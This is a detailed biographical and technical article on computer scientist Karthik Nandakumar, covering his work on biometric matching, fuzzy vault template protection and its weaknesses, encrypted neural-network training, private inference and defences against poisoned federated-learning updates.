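# Karthik Nandakumar's career in biometrics and trustworthy machine learning

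## His career and the basics of biometric recognition

Karthik Nandakumar is a computer scientist who works on biometric recognition, the automatic recognition of people by traits such as their fingerprints or faces, and on the security and privacy of machine learning. He is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at Michigan State University (MSU) in East Lansing. He also keeps a post in computer vision at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. His MSU profile page lists that post as "affiliated" associate professor, while his MBZUAI page lists it as "adjunct". His research group, the Security, Privacy and Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence (SPriNT-AI) Lab, works at both universities.

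He earned a bachelor's degree in engineering from Anna University in Chennai in 2002 and moved to MSU for graduate study. There he completed master's degrees in computer science (2005) and statistics (2007), and a PhD in computer science in 2008 under Anil Jain, a specialist in pattern recognition and biometrics. His thesis, *Multibiometric Systems*, covers ways to combine several biometric sources and protect the data such systems store. In the acknowledgments, he thanks Authentec, which made fingerprint sensors, and NEC Labs America for internships.

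He spent the next twelve years in Singapore. From 2008 to 2014 he was a scientist at the Institute for Infocomm Research, part of the government research agency A*STAR, and in 2012 he also earned a master's degree in management of technology from the National University of Singapore. From 2014 to 2020 he was a research staff member at IBM Research. In these two jobs he worked on video surveillance and blockchain, among other things, according to MBZUAI's *Aligning research and student careers*, an interview from February 2022. He had been at MBZUAI for 15 months at the time, so he arrived around November 2020. The opening came through Jain, who sat on the new university's board.

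Nandakumar returned to Michigan in spring 2025 as one of seven new faculty members in MSU's College of Engineering (*MSU Engineering adds seven new faculty in Spring 2025*, 2025). The author notes in the second edition of his textbook, published in October 2024, still list him at MBZUAI.

### Books, awards and patents

That textbook is *Introduction to Biometrics*, which Jain, Ross and Nandakumar (2011) wrote for undergraduate and graduate students. Arun Ross had served on Nandakumar's thesis committee. Jain, Ross and colleagues (2024) added a fourth author for the new edition, Thomas Swearingen, a doctoral student at MSU. Nandakumar also co-wrote the *Handbook of Multibiometrics* (2006), two years before he finished his doctorate.

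Most of his awards also go back to his doctoral years. The journal *Pattern Recognition* gave him a best paper award in 2005, and MSU's College of Engineering gave him its Fitch H. Beach award for outstanding graduate research in 2008. (One list on MBZUAI's page misprints the Beach award's year as 2018, a decade after he left MSU, but the same page has 2008 further up.) Two more prizes went to papers on the fuzzy vault, a scheme that hides a secret key and a person's biometric data among decoy points, so that a close enough sample recovers the key. An early version of *A hybrid biometric cryptosystem for securing fingerprint minutiae templates* (2010) won the best scientific paper award in the biometrics track of the 2008 International Conference on Pattern Recognition. In 2010, the IEEE Signal Processing Society gave him its *Young Author Best Paper Award* for a 2007 article with Jain and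 Sharath Pankanti on a working fingerprint vault. His peers therefore honoured his work on protecting biometric data at least as much as his work on recognizing people. Speaking about his thesis, he told MBZUAI, "This is the reason I became interested in security and privacy research."

The 2007 article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. Nandakumar was an associate editor of the journal from 2015 to 2019, won its award for outstanding editorial board member in 2019, and is now a senior area editor. A board list from CORE, an Australasian body that ranks computing journals and conferences, shows that he already held the senior post while at IBM. He has also been vice president for education of the IEEE Biometrics Council.

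MBZUAI credits him with 15 US patents and six pending applications, but the count looks out of date, since other lists show at least 16 patents. Patent Leaderboard, a website that compiles patent records, lists two grants for 2020, six for 2022, five for 2023 and two for 2024, and a co-inventor's list includes one more from August 2021. The patents come from his IBM years, although many were granted after he left. The two from 2020 concern blockchains, and one of them has a biometric element. Most of the later ones cover ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Pankanti, his co-author on the fuzzy vault, is a co-inventor on most of them.

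### How a biometric system decides

A person can prove identity with something they know, such as a password, something they carry, such as a card, or something they are. In his thesis, Nandakumar argues for the third option partly because passwords are weak. An eight-character password should in theory give 56 bits of security, but people choose predictable ones, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated that they effectively give about 18 bits. That equals roughly 260,000 equally likely guesses, which a computer can try quickly. People also share and forget their passwords, and they can deny a transaction by claiming that someone stole their password.

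A biometric system begins with enrolment. A sensor captures a sample, such as an image of a fingertip, and software reduces it to a set of features. For fingerprints these are usually the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The system stores this feature set as the person's template. When someone later asks for access, the sensor takes a new sample, the software extracts its features in the same way, and a program called the matcher compares them with the template. The matcher produces a match score *S*, which measures how similar the two sets of features are. The system then compares the score with a threshold, which Nandakumar writes as η (the Greek letter eta). It accepts the person if *S* ≥ η and rejects them otherwise.

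The threshold is necessary because two samples from one person almost never agree exactly. The finger lands at a different angle, pressure stretches the skin, and dirt builds up on the sensor. Nandakumar's thesis gives an example in which the software found 33 minutiae in one impression of a finger and 26 in another taken on a different day, but only 16 corresponded. Samples from two different people can also look alike, as the faces of identical twins do. The scores of genuine users and impostors therefore overlap, and no threshold separates them perfectly.

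Two rates describe how well a given threshold does. The genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of attempts by the right person that the system accepts, and the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of attempts by the wrong person that it accepts. In symbols:

GAR(η) = P(*S* ≥ η | genuine)

FAR(η) = P(*S* ≥ η | impostor)

The false reject rate, which many test reports use instead, is 1 − GAR.

Suppose, as an invented example, that five attempts by the right person score 52, 61, 70, 78 and 90, and five attempts by other people score 20, 31, 38, 47 and 58. Three possible thresholds then give these rates:

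| Threshold | GAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 40% |
| 55 | 80% | 20% |
| 65 | 60% | 0% |

Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also more legitimate users. Real systems have the same trade-off at much lower error rates. For a face matcher whose scores NIST had released, Nandakumar found that a threshold of 74 gave a GAR of 85.5% and an FAR of 0.6%. At that threshold, the system would reject 145 of every 1,000 attempts by legitimate users and accept 6 of every 1,000 by impostors. The operator can choose a different threshold, but only better samples, a better matcher or additional evidence can improve both rates at once.

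Accuracy has improved much since then. The 2006 fingerprint test cited in the thesis had a false reject rate of 2.2% at an FAR of 2.2%. In a 2021 lecture, Jain gave a GAR of 99.96% at an FAR of 0.01%. That is 4 wrong refusals in 10,000 genuine attempts instead of 220, with a far stricter limit on false accepts. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different fingerprints, and the 2006 test deliberately included manual workers and elderly people, whose prints are often hard to read.

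Neither rate includes people whom the system fails to enrol, because they produce no match scores. NIST reported that about 2% of the population cannot give a good fingerprint because of hand-related disabilities, cuts and bruises, or very dry or oily skin. A system can therefore have a high GAR even if some people cannot use it at all.

All of this describes verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system checks one template. In identification, the person makes no claim, so the system searches every template and picks the one with the highest score, if that score clears the threshold. This is much harder. At 100 microseconds per comparison, searching one million templates takes 100 seconds. If each comparison has an FAR of 0.01%, a person who isn't in the database would match about 100 of those templates by chance, on average. The FBI's fingerprint system, which held more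 than 80 million people when Nandakumar wrote, therefore returned a short list of candidates and left the final decision to a human examiner.

### Spoofs and stolen templates

Nandakumar argues in the thesis that a biometric system with an FAR of 0.01% is safer than a four-digit PIN, although one success in 10,000 impostor attempts matches the odds of guessing a random PIN. Many people choose PINs such as 1234 or a year of birth, so a PIN gives less protection than its length suggests. To guess biometric features, an attacker has to know how the system represents them and then find a way to bypass the sensor and submit them.

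The argument holds against guessing, but an attacker could instead use a spoof attack, presenting a fake copy of the right person's trait. FAR does not measure this risk, because it comes from comparing samples of different people, as when an impostor presents their own finger. An attacker can lift a fingerprint from a surface the victim has touched and make an artificial finger from it. Signatures and voices are even easier to imitate. The usual defence is liveness detection, which checks that the sample comes from a living person at the sensor.

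Nandakumar's emphasis appears to have shifted on how easily biometrics can be forged. Early in his thesis, he lists resistance to forgery among the advantages of biometric traits, and he discusses fake fingers only later in the chapter. In 2022 he told MBZUAI that "one can easily fool a biometric system", giving the example of the latex-coated fingertip seen in movies.

To spoof a system with a lifted print, an attacker has to get physically close to the victim or to something the victim has handled. A stolen template removes that obstacle, which is why the thesis treats the template database as a critical weakness. A thief anywhere can send the template straight to the matcher in place of a fresh sample, or use it to reconstruct a physical fake that may work on every other system that relies on the same finger or face.

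Someone whose biometric data is stolen has little recourse. A stolen password becomes useless once its owner changes it, but people cannot replace their fingerprints. They can switch to another finger only a few times, and they have only one face.

Template theft also threatens privacy, even if the thief never tries to break in anywhere. Because the same trait identifies a person everywhere, someone with templates from unrelated databases can link that person's records. In the interview, Nandakumar warned that whoever gets hold of such data can track people across applications. The risk exists even without theft. Disney World in Orlando collected visitors' fingerprints to stop them from sharing tickets, but according to the thesis, someone could later search the same prints against a criminal database or connect them to health records.

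One remedy is to replace the database with smart cards that users carry. In Nandakumar's description, each card contains the sensor, the matcher and the user's template, and the biometric data never leaves it. He objected in 2008 that such cards were expensive and that users would have to carry them at all times. Smartphones have largely removed both drawbacks, since people carry them anyway. In his Shenzhen lecture *Biometrics*, Jain (2026) counts phone unlocking and payment among the field's success stories. In both, the comparison takes place on the device.

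His third objection still stands, that a card holding one person's template cannot be used to check whether that person has already enrolled under another name. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, has to make this check, and Jain describes it as searching for duplicates among 1.5 billion people on a central server. Such systems have to store the templates together, and the remaining option is to store them in a form that is useless to a thief.

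## Doctoral research at Michigan State: combining biometrics and protecting templates

A multibiometric system, which combines sources such as iris and fingerprint, can recognize people more accurately, but it has to store several templates for each person. In his thesis, Nandakumar worked on both combining sources and protecting templates. George Stockman, Bill Punch and Sarat Dass served on his committee with Ross. He thanks Salil Prabhakar and Pankanti, who worked at IBM, for their help with template protection.

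### Combining match scores

A multibiometric system can combine its sources at several stages. Images and feature sets hold the most information, but there is no obvious way to merge a fingerprint with a face. A matcher's yes-or-no decision is easy to combine with others but doesn't show how close the comparison was. Like most researchers at the time, Nandakumar combined match scores, which hold more information than decisions and are easier to combine than images or feature sets.

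Scores from different matchers are hard to compare. In data that NIST released, one face matcher gave scores from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 100. Some matchers measure distance instead of similarity, so a lower score means a closer match. Designers usually rescaled the scores to a common range and added them up, but they had to find the right scaling and weights for each system by trial and error.

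Nandakumar's method turns the scores from one attempt, written *s*, into a single number called the likelihood ratio:

L(*s*) = f_gen(*s*) / f_imp(*s*)

Here f_gen is the density of scores among genuine users, meaning how common scores near *s* are in that group, and f_imp is the density among impostors. The system accepts the person if L(*s*) is at least τ, a threshold the operator chooses to get the desired FAR.

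Suppose, as an invented example, that someone gets a face score of 0.6 and a fingerprint score of 55, and that the system needs a ratio of at least 50:

| Score | Density among genuine users | Density among impostors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Fingerprint, 55 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 |

If the two scores are statistically independent, the system can multiply their ratios. The product is 80, so the system accepts the person, although neither score would have been enough alone. If the finger is smudged and gets a score that is twice as common among impostors as among genuine users, its ratio is 0.5. The product falls to 2, and the system rejects the person.

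According to the Neyman-Pearson theorem, a basic result in statistics, no other rule with the same false accept rate (FAR) has a higher genuine accept rate (GAR) than the likelihood ratio test. Each combination of scores that the system accepts lets in some genuine users and some impostors. To let in the most genuine users at a fixed FAR, the system should start with the combinations that let in the most genuine users per impostor and work down the list until it reaches that FAR. The likelihood ratio ranks the combinations in this order.

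The theorem applies only if the designer knows the two densities, but in practice the designer has only a sample of scores from which to estimate them. A single bell curve fits such samples badly, because match scores often have long tails and more than one peak. Nandakumar therefore used a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves with different centres and widths. An algorithm by Mário Figueiredo and Jain sets the number of curves automatically. For one pair of face matchers, it used 12 curves for the genuine scores and 19 for the impostor scores.

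The likelihood ratio was not new to biometrics. NIST had compared eight ways of combining scores on data from 187,000 people and found that multiplying likelihood ratios was the most consistently accurate, but also the most complex to implement because of the density estimates. Nandakumar's contribution was a simpler way to make those estimates, along with tests on several databases. At an FAR of 0.01%, he got these GARs:

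| Database | Sources | Best single matcher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST-Multimodal (517 people) | Two fingers, two face matchers | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| NIST-Fingerprint (6,000 people) | Two fingers | 83.5% | 91.4% |
| NIST-Face (3,000 people) | Two face matchers | 71.2% | 77.2% |
| XM2VTS (295 people) | Five face and three speech matchers | 89.5% | 98.7% |

The gain was smallest for the two face matchers, which tend to make the same mistakes because they work from the same images.

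The method can also account for image quality. A blurred image provides little evidence of who the person is, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1, which leaves the product almost unchanged. To do this, Nandakumar estimated the densities of score and quality together. He tested the idea on WVU-Multimodal, a West Virginia University database of irises and fingerprints, at a strict FAR of 0.001%. The GAR was 66.7% with irises alone, 85.3% with irises and fingerprints, and 90% with image quality added. The database's makers created its 320 artificial people by pairing irises from one collection with fingerprints from another.

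Adding rescaled scores did about as well as the likelihood ratio on NIST-Multimodal. It did worse on XM2VTS, where some matchers' scores clustered near −1 and 1, but did about as well there too once Nandakumar spread those scores out. The likelihood ratio's main advantage is therefore that it works well on different data without such adjustments.

Using more sources takes more of the user's time, so Nandakumar also tested a system that asks for a second source only if the first leaves doubt. On the NIST fingerprint data, about 93% of genuine attempts needed only the right index finger. The GAR was 94.2% at an FAR of 0.2%, compared with 94.6% when every attempt used both fingers.

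### How the fuzzy vault works

Standard encryption gives stored templates only limited protection. It turns small differences between two samples of the same finger into large ones, so a system cannot compare the encrypted versions. The system has to decrypt the template at every authentication attempt, which exposes it, and anyone who steals the decryption key can read the stored templates.

Ari Juels and Madhu Sudan proposed the fuzzy vault in 2002 to get around this. Their scheme uses the secret key to determine a polynomial and the template to determine points on its curve, then hides these points among random decoys called chaff.

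A small example shows the steps, using arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The secret is the polynomial P(*x*) = 3 + 2*x*, and the template is the set {1, 4, 7}.

1. The system calculates P(1) = 5, P(4) = 0 and P(7) = 6, which gives the genuine points (1, 5), (4, 0) and (7, 6).
2. It adds three decoys that do not lie on the polynomial: (2, 9), (5, 1) and (9, 4).
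3. It shuffles the six points, stores them as the vault, and deletes the template and the polynomial.

Later the same person gives a new sample, and the software reads it as {1, 7, 8}. The system picks out the vault points whose first number is in this set, (1, 5) and (7, 6). Two points determine a straight line, and the slope of this one is (6 − 5)/(7 − 1), or 1/6, which equals 2 modulo 11 because 6 × 2 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The constant term is 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. The system has recovered the secret, 3 + 2*x*, although one of the three features was wrong. An impostor with the sample {2, 7, 8} would pick (2, 9) and (7, 6) and get the wrong secret, 8 + 6*x*.

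The fingerprint vault works the same way with larger numbers. The software describes each minutia by its position and direction, which it rounds and packs into a 16-bit number. It selects 18 to 36 clear, well-separated minutiae and adds about ten times as many decoys. It needs *n* + 1 genuine points to recover the key from a polynomial of degree *n*, so it tries sets of *n* + 1 matching points until one produces a key with the right checksum, a short code that it added to the key at enrolment.

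Lining up the new print with the old one is difficult because the system no longer has a readable template to compare it with. Building on work by Umut Uludag and Jain, Nandakumar stored a separate set of points where the fingerprint's ridges curve most sharply. The software finds the same kind of points in the new print, pairs each one with the nearest stored point, and moves the print to bring the pairs closer together. It repeats the pairing and moving until the fit stops improving. Nandakumar assumed that the stored points reveal nothing about the minutiae, but he recognized that an attacker might use them to work out the direction of the ridges and rule out decoys that point the wrong way. He suggested adding decoys that follow the ridges.

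On a public database of 100 fingers, Uludag and Jain's earlier vault opened in 61 of 100 genuine attempts. Better alignment alone raised this to 74. Choosing minutiae by image quality and allowing for stretched skin brought it to 91, with one false accept in 9,900 impostor attempts. In that case, nine of the impostor's minutiae matched the victim's in position and direction.

### One vault for iris and fingerprint

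For systems with two sources, Nandakumar wanted to put both templates in one vault, because separate vaults would add little security. He compares this to guessing PINs. If a system checks two four-digit PINs separately, an attacker needs at most 20,000 guesses to find both, while a single eight-digit PIN takes up to 100 million.

Irises did not fit the scheme at first because a fuzzy vault needs a set of features whose order doesn't matter, and software usually stores an iris as an iriscode, a long string of bits in a fixed order. Nandakumar cut the iriscode into 48 pieces of 1,023 bits each and generated a random 16-bit number for each piece. An error-correcting code stretches each number to 1,023 bits, and the system stores the result after mixing it with the matching piece of iriscode. The system can recover the number using a new iriscode from the same eye, even if up to 247 of the 1,023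 bits are wrong. The 48 numbers go into the vault the same way minutiae do.

The combined vault contained up to 84 genuine points, 48 from the iris and 36 from the finger, among 800 decoys. In his thesis abstract, Nandakumar reports a genuine accept rate of 98.2% at a false accept rate below 0.01%, compared with 88% for the iris vault and 78.8% for the fingerprint vault. He estimates the security at about 49 bits, compared with 41 bits for two separate vaults. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs, so the combined vault requires about 250 times as many.

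The combined vault opens with any 14 genuine points, whichever source they come from. A good iris image can therefore make up for a smudged fingerprint, which helps to explain the high GAR. For the same reason, an attacker with a good enough copy of one trait might not need the other.

The test had only 108 artificial people, made by pairing irises with unrelated fingerprints, so 98.2% means that 106 of them were accepted. That is too few people to measure how often very rare false accepts would occur.

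### Weaknesses and redesigns

The estimates in bits count how many sets of points a thief would have to try. In the toy example, the six points form 15 pairs, and 3 of these give the right line, so a thief needs about 5 guesses. In general, for a vault with *t* points, of which *r* are genuine, and a polynomial of degree *n*:

security in bits = log₂ [ C(*t*, *n* + 1) / C(*r*, *n* + 1) ]

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A fingerprint vault with 330 points, 30 of them genuine, and a polynomial of degree 10 has about 40 bits of security (roughly two trillion guesses), while cryptographers usually want at least 128 bits.

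Even 40 bits is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that a thief cannot tell minutiae from decoys. Real minutiae cluster near the centre of a fingerprint, but Nandakumar's software spread the decoys evenly. A thief who knows this can try the central points first, which Nandakumar estimated would reduce the security to about 27 bits, or some 130 million guesses. He proposed placing decoys where real minutiae tend to fall. His estimate of 49 bits for the combined vault also assumes evenly spread minutiae, so it is probably too high.

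A thief who steals a vault can also exploit false accepts instead of guessing points, by trying other people's fingerprints until one opens it. In one of Nandakumar's tests with a polynomial of degree 10, the false accept rate was 0.08%. At that rate a thief would need about 1,250 prints on average, equivalent to only about 10 bits of security. This is a more serious problem than the uneven minutiae, and better decoys would not solve it. An attacker who can change the stored vault can also replace a few decoys with points from their own finger. The vault then opens for both people, and the real user may never notice.

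The third weakness is that a thief can link two vaults made from the same biometric data. Suppose a second organization protects the template {1, 4, 7} with a new key and new decoys at 3, 6 and 10. The only first numbers that appear in both vaults are 1, 4 and 7, so comparing the vaults shows that they belong to the same person and reveals the template. Replacing a stolen vault doesn't solve this, because the replacement would make the comparison possible. Walter Scheirer and Terrance Boult described such attacks in a University of Colorado report in February 2007. Nandakumar finished his thesis a year later and accepts in it that the plain vault has this flaw.

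By then his group had published a response, *Hardening Fingerprint Fuzzy Vault Using Password* (Nandakumar, Nagar and Jain, 2007), which added a password at two stages. Before building the vault, the software divides the fingerprint into quarters, rearranges them, and shifts and turns the minutiae in each quarter by amounts that depend on the password. Afterwards it encrypts the vault with a key derived from the same password.

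Rearranging the minutiae prevents linking, because a different password gives a different set of points. It also lets a user replace a stolen vault. It spreads the minutiae more evenly, so they are harder to tell from decoys, and it makes other people's fingerprints less likely to match. The encryption stops an attacker from inserting their own points. In tests on two databases, Nandakumar and colleagues recorded no false accepts, but false rejects increased, partly because a minutia near the edge of a quarter can end up in the wrong one. The GAR fell by 1 to 5 percentage points on the public database, depending on the settings, and by about 4 to 7 on MSU's own.

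They estimate the security at 58 to 70 bits if an attacker has neither the password nor the fingerprint. If the fingerprint leaks, the password still provides 18 to 30 bits, whereas the plain vault provides none. If the password leaks, security drops back to about 40 bits and the attacker can undo the shifts, so linking and false accepts should become problems again. The user also has to remember a password, which biometrics was supposed to make unnecessary.

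The group's hybrid vault uses the pattern of ridges around each minutia to lock the second number of each point, and it needs no password. Its early version won the 2008 conference prize. An impostor has to match the ridges as well as the positions, which makes false accepts rarer and guessing harder. The vault does not prevent linking, because the first numbers remain visible.

Other researchers changed the vault itself. Yevgeniy Dodis, Leonid Reyzin and Adam Smith had already designed a version without decoys in 2004. According to Nandakumar and colleagues, it prevents attacks that pick out or replace decoys, but not linking attacks. In *Security Considerations in Minutiae-Based Fuzzy Vaults* (2015), Benjamin Tams, Preda Mihăilescu and Axel Munk redesigned the single-finger vault to resist the known linking attacks and to keep the alignment data from leaking information about the print.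 But they could not remove the threat from false accepts, and concluded that one finger is not enough for acceptable security. They recommended using several fingers or several kinds of biometric data, as Nandakumar had done in his combined vault.

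## Singapore and Abu Dhabi: privacy and security in machine learning

### From templates to encrypted data

After moving to Singapore in 2008, Nandakumar continued to work on template protection with Jain and Jain's doctoral student Abhishek Nagar, who had helped add passwords to the fuzzy vault. In *Multibiometric Cryptosystems Based on Feature-Level Fusion*, Nagar, Nandakumar and Jain (2012) merged the features from different traits before protecting them, as Nandakumar had done with the combined vault in his own thesis. Nandakumar also served on the committee for Nagar's thesis, *Biometric template security* (2012), which is about the weaknesses of stored templates.

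In a 2015 review, he and Jain examined why template protection schemes performed worse in practice than in theory. Software still could not extract features that stay the same from one sample to the next. Researchers also knew too little about how biometric features are distributed to calculate how hard a protected template is to reverse or link. Systems still needed a password or other secret to prevent linking, as his 2007 vault did.

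Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, avoids the first difficulty. The system can run an ordinary matcher on an encrypted sample and an encrypted template, so it can tolerate small differences between them. *Biometric Template Security*, NYU Abu Dhabi's abstract of a 2017 talk, lists it among the main approaches to template protection. Nandakumar was still lecturing on the subject in 2024, with slides titled *Biometric Matching in Encrypted Domain*. The technique works on any data, and at IBM he applied it to training neural networks.

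### Training a network on encrypted images

A toy scheme with the secret key 101 shows what homomorphic encryption permits. To encrypt a bit, the owner adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101 to it. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 505 = 512, and another is 1 + 4 + 404 = 409. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

Someone without the key can still multiply and add the encrypted numbers. Their product, 209,408, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the product of the two bits. Their sum, 921, leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the last binary digit of 1 + 1. Any calculation on bits can be built from these two operations.

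The remainders grow, however. Multiplying by 409 again raises 35 to 175, which is more than 101, so the owner sees a remainder of 74 and reads 0 instead of 1. Real schemes are far more secure than this one, but they have the same problem, which cryptographers call noise. A slow operation called bootstrapping solves it by refreshing an encrypted number before the noise makes it decrypt incorrectly.

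In *Towards Deep Neural Network Training on Encrypted Data* (2019), Nandakumar, Ratha and colleagues considered a data owner, such as a hospital, that wants an outside company to train a model. The owner encrypts the data, and the company trains the model without decrypting the data. The company then returns the model encrypted, so only the owner can read it. The team believed it was the first to attempt this for a deep network without any exchange between the two sides during training. Shai Halevi, a cryptographer and one of the four authors, had co-written HElib, the encryption software they used.

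They chose an easy task, recognizing handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. They still had to simplify it, so they cropped each image and shrank it from 28 × 28 pixels to 8 × 8, which cut the number of parameters the network had to learn from 104,938 to 2,778. They also replaced decimal numbers with 8-bit and 16-bit integers. They used an encrypted table to look up values of the sigmoid, a function that the network applies to each neuron's output.

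Another saving came from the way they packed the data. One encrypted number in their test setting had room for 60 values. The obvious choice is to fill it with different pixels from one image, but they used the same pixel from 60 images, so that each operation worked on all 60 at once. Processing one batch of 60 images took this long:

| Network | Packing | Processor threads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
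| Full size | Improved | 1 | About 1.5 days |
| Small | Obvious | 1 | About 14 hours |
| Small | Improved | 1 | 9 hours 24 minutes |
| Small | Obvious | 30 | About 6.5 hours |
| Small | Improved | 30 | 40 minutes |

The reported 96% accuracy comes from training the small integer network on unencrypted data. The team then ran a single batch both with and without encryption and confirmed that the results were identical, which is good evidence that encryption would not change the accuracy. Training the whole network under encryption would have been impractical, because 50 passes through the training images make 50,000 batches, which at 40 minutes each would take almost four years.

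Those times also come from a setting that Nandakumar and colleagues describe as too weak to be secure. At about 80 bits of security, one neuron took 919 seconds, up from 14, though each encrypted number then held 1,800 values instead of 60. They estimated that encrypted training was 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary training, and presented their system as a baseline for others to improve on.

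*Glyph* (2019) offered a faster method than Nandakumar and colleagues' and criticized the use of lookup tables. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) criticizes the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, in a 2019 workshop paper that appears to be theirs. In deeper networks, the corrections this function produces shrink towards zero before they reach the early layers. Nandakumar and colleagues had chosen their loss function because it required little computation under encryption, and acknowledged that it might not be the best for the task.

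His blockchain work left little public record beyond the patents.

### The SPriNT-AI Lab

According to Nandakumar's SPriNT-AI Lab at MBZUAI, machine learning starts with a problem someone faces and ends with an action that affects them. The lab's members therefore want every step to be trustworthy, from the data and the model to its predictions and the actions people take based on them.

In 2022, the lab was working on an early project with Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, to inspect solar plants with drones. The software had to find defects and dust in video of the panels, then recommend when to clean or repair them. Nandakumar saw similar uses in inspecting gas pipelines, power lines and nuclear plants.

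In his 2022 interview with MBZUAI, Nandakumar said deep learning was "still in its infancy" and had a long way to go before it could "really change applications". Researchers had made it accurate, he said, but not completely secure, and he thought it needed too much computing power. He said that, in his experience in industry, nobody wanted to buy software to watch CCTV around the clock because it cost too much to run. He expected people to keep watching the screens until that improved.

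Toluwani Aremu was one of Nandakumar's master's students, with Hisham Cholakkal as the second adviser. His MBZUAI profile also lists papers with Faris Almalik, Naif Alkhunaizi, Sayed Hashim and Otabek Nazarov, without indicating which of them he supervised. Mohammad Yaqub is a co-author on three of these papers, which cover cancer data, automatic chest X-ray reports, and medical image classifiers that withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. Nandakumar later worked with Koushik Srivatsan, Fahad Shamshad and Muzammal Naseer on STEREO, a method for removing concepts from image generators.

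### Private inference with PolyKervNets

Running a trained network on encrypted data takes far less computation than training it. In private inference, a customer gets a prediction from a company's model without revealing the input. This can be done with homomorphic encryption or with secure multiparty computation, in which the two sides calculate the answer together without showing each other their data.

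Both methods work well for addition and multiplication but poorly for the ReLU, a function that most image networks apply after each layer. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the computer has to find out whether a hidden number is negative. In multiparty computation, this usually requires a resource-intensive technique called a garbled circuit.

In his 2022 master's thesis, *PolyKervNets*, Aremu removed the ReLU entirely. An ordinary layer multiplies a patch of the image, *x*, by a set of weights, *w*, and adds a constant *b*. A PolyKervNet layer raises the result to a power as well:

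output = (*x*ᵀ*w* + *c*)^*d* + *b*

Here *x*ᵀ*w* is the sum of the products of matching entries in *x* and *w*, *d* is usually 2, and the network learns *c* during training. Squaring makes the network nonlinear, as a ReLU would, but uses only multiplication and addition. Aremu made multiparty inference about 30 times faster on standard networks such as ResNet-18, with little loss of accuracy. He and Nandakumar presented the method at a conference in February 2023.

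Repeated squaring makes deep networks unstable. Squaring 3 four times gives 9, 81, 6,561 and then about 43 million. In *Regularized PolyKervNets*, Aremu (2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An 18-layer PolyKervNet trained from scratch was 66.4% accurate, almost the same as the ReLU version at 66.6%. Versions with 32 and 50 layers failed to train because their numbers overflowed.

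Aremu added a learned scaling factor to keep the values small and tried different training settings. When training started from pretrained networks, these changes raised accuracy to 88.4% with 32 layers and 83.4% with 50. The ReLU versions reached 94.8% and 95.3%, so the stabilized networks were still considerably less accurate. Other groups have since trained polynomial networks on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs.

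### Poisoned updates in federated learning

Federated learning, like encryption, can keep data private. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a server, which averages them into a shared model and sends it back. Hospitals can therefore train a model together without exchanging patients' images. Its weakness is that it relies on the participants to send correct parameters.

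If three hospitals send updates of 0.10, 0.12 and 5.0 for one parameter, and the third is malicious, the plain average is 1.74, far from either honest hospital's update. In *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging*, Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues (2022) proposed Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS), a defence that gives unusual updates less weight.

The server first measures how far apart each pair of updates is, in both size and direction. A standard statistical method then uses these distances to give each participant an outlier score *r*, and the server converts the scores into weights:

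*w*ᵢ = e^(−*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−*r*ⱼ)

If the scores in the example were 0.5, 0.5 and 6, the malicious hospital would get a weight of about 0.2% and the weighted average would be 0.12. Unlike several older defences, DOS does not need an estimate of how many participants are malicious.

Alkhunaizi and colleagues tested it with ten simulated participants and 191,456 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares DOS with the plain average, the median of each parameter, and Krum, which keeps only the most typical update:

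| Attack | Average | Median | Krum | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| One participant trains on wrong labels | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Two send noise, two use wrong labels | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Four send noise | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Four send noise or enlarged updates | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The median matched or slightly beat DOS until the last attack, when it nearly collapsed. The main advantage of DOS is therefore that it held up in every case. DOS also beat Krum by 0.65 to 0.50 against a more sophisticated attack, but that attack was designed to defeat Krum, and the attackers did not know which defence they faced. An attacker who knew about DOS might do better.

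DOS also depends on an honest majority. On a set of skin images, the AUC stayed near 0.70 with up to half the participants malicious. It fell to 0.55 at 60%, because malicious updates were then the norm.

### Who contributes what

A participant's updates can also look unusual for good reasons. A specialist hospital may hold most of the images of a rare disease, and a server that favours typical updates could discard information the other participants lack. Alkhunaizi and colleagues had planned to work next on fairness between participants, and Nandakumar has since published several methods for measuring each participant's contribution. In 2025 he, Nurbek Tastan and Samuel Horváth introduced Aequa, which gives better models to participants who contribute more, and CYCle, which helps participants choose whom to work with.

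Two papers from 2026 estimate contributions without test data or self-reports, which participants could falsify. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) measures how varied each participant's update to the network's last layer is. It uses von Neumann entropy, −Σλ log λ, where each λ is the share of the update that lies in one direction. The entropy is zero if the whole update lies in one direction and highest if the shares are equal. The scores closely tracked how accurate each participant's model was on its own.

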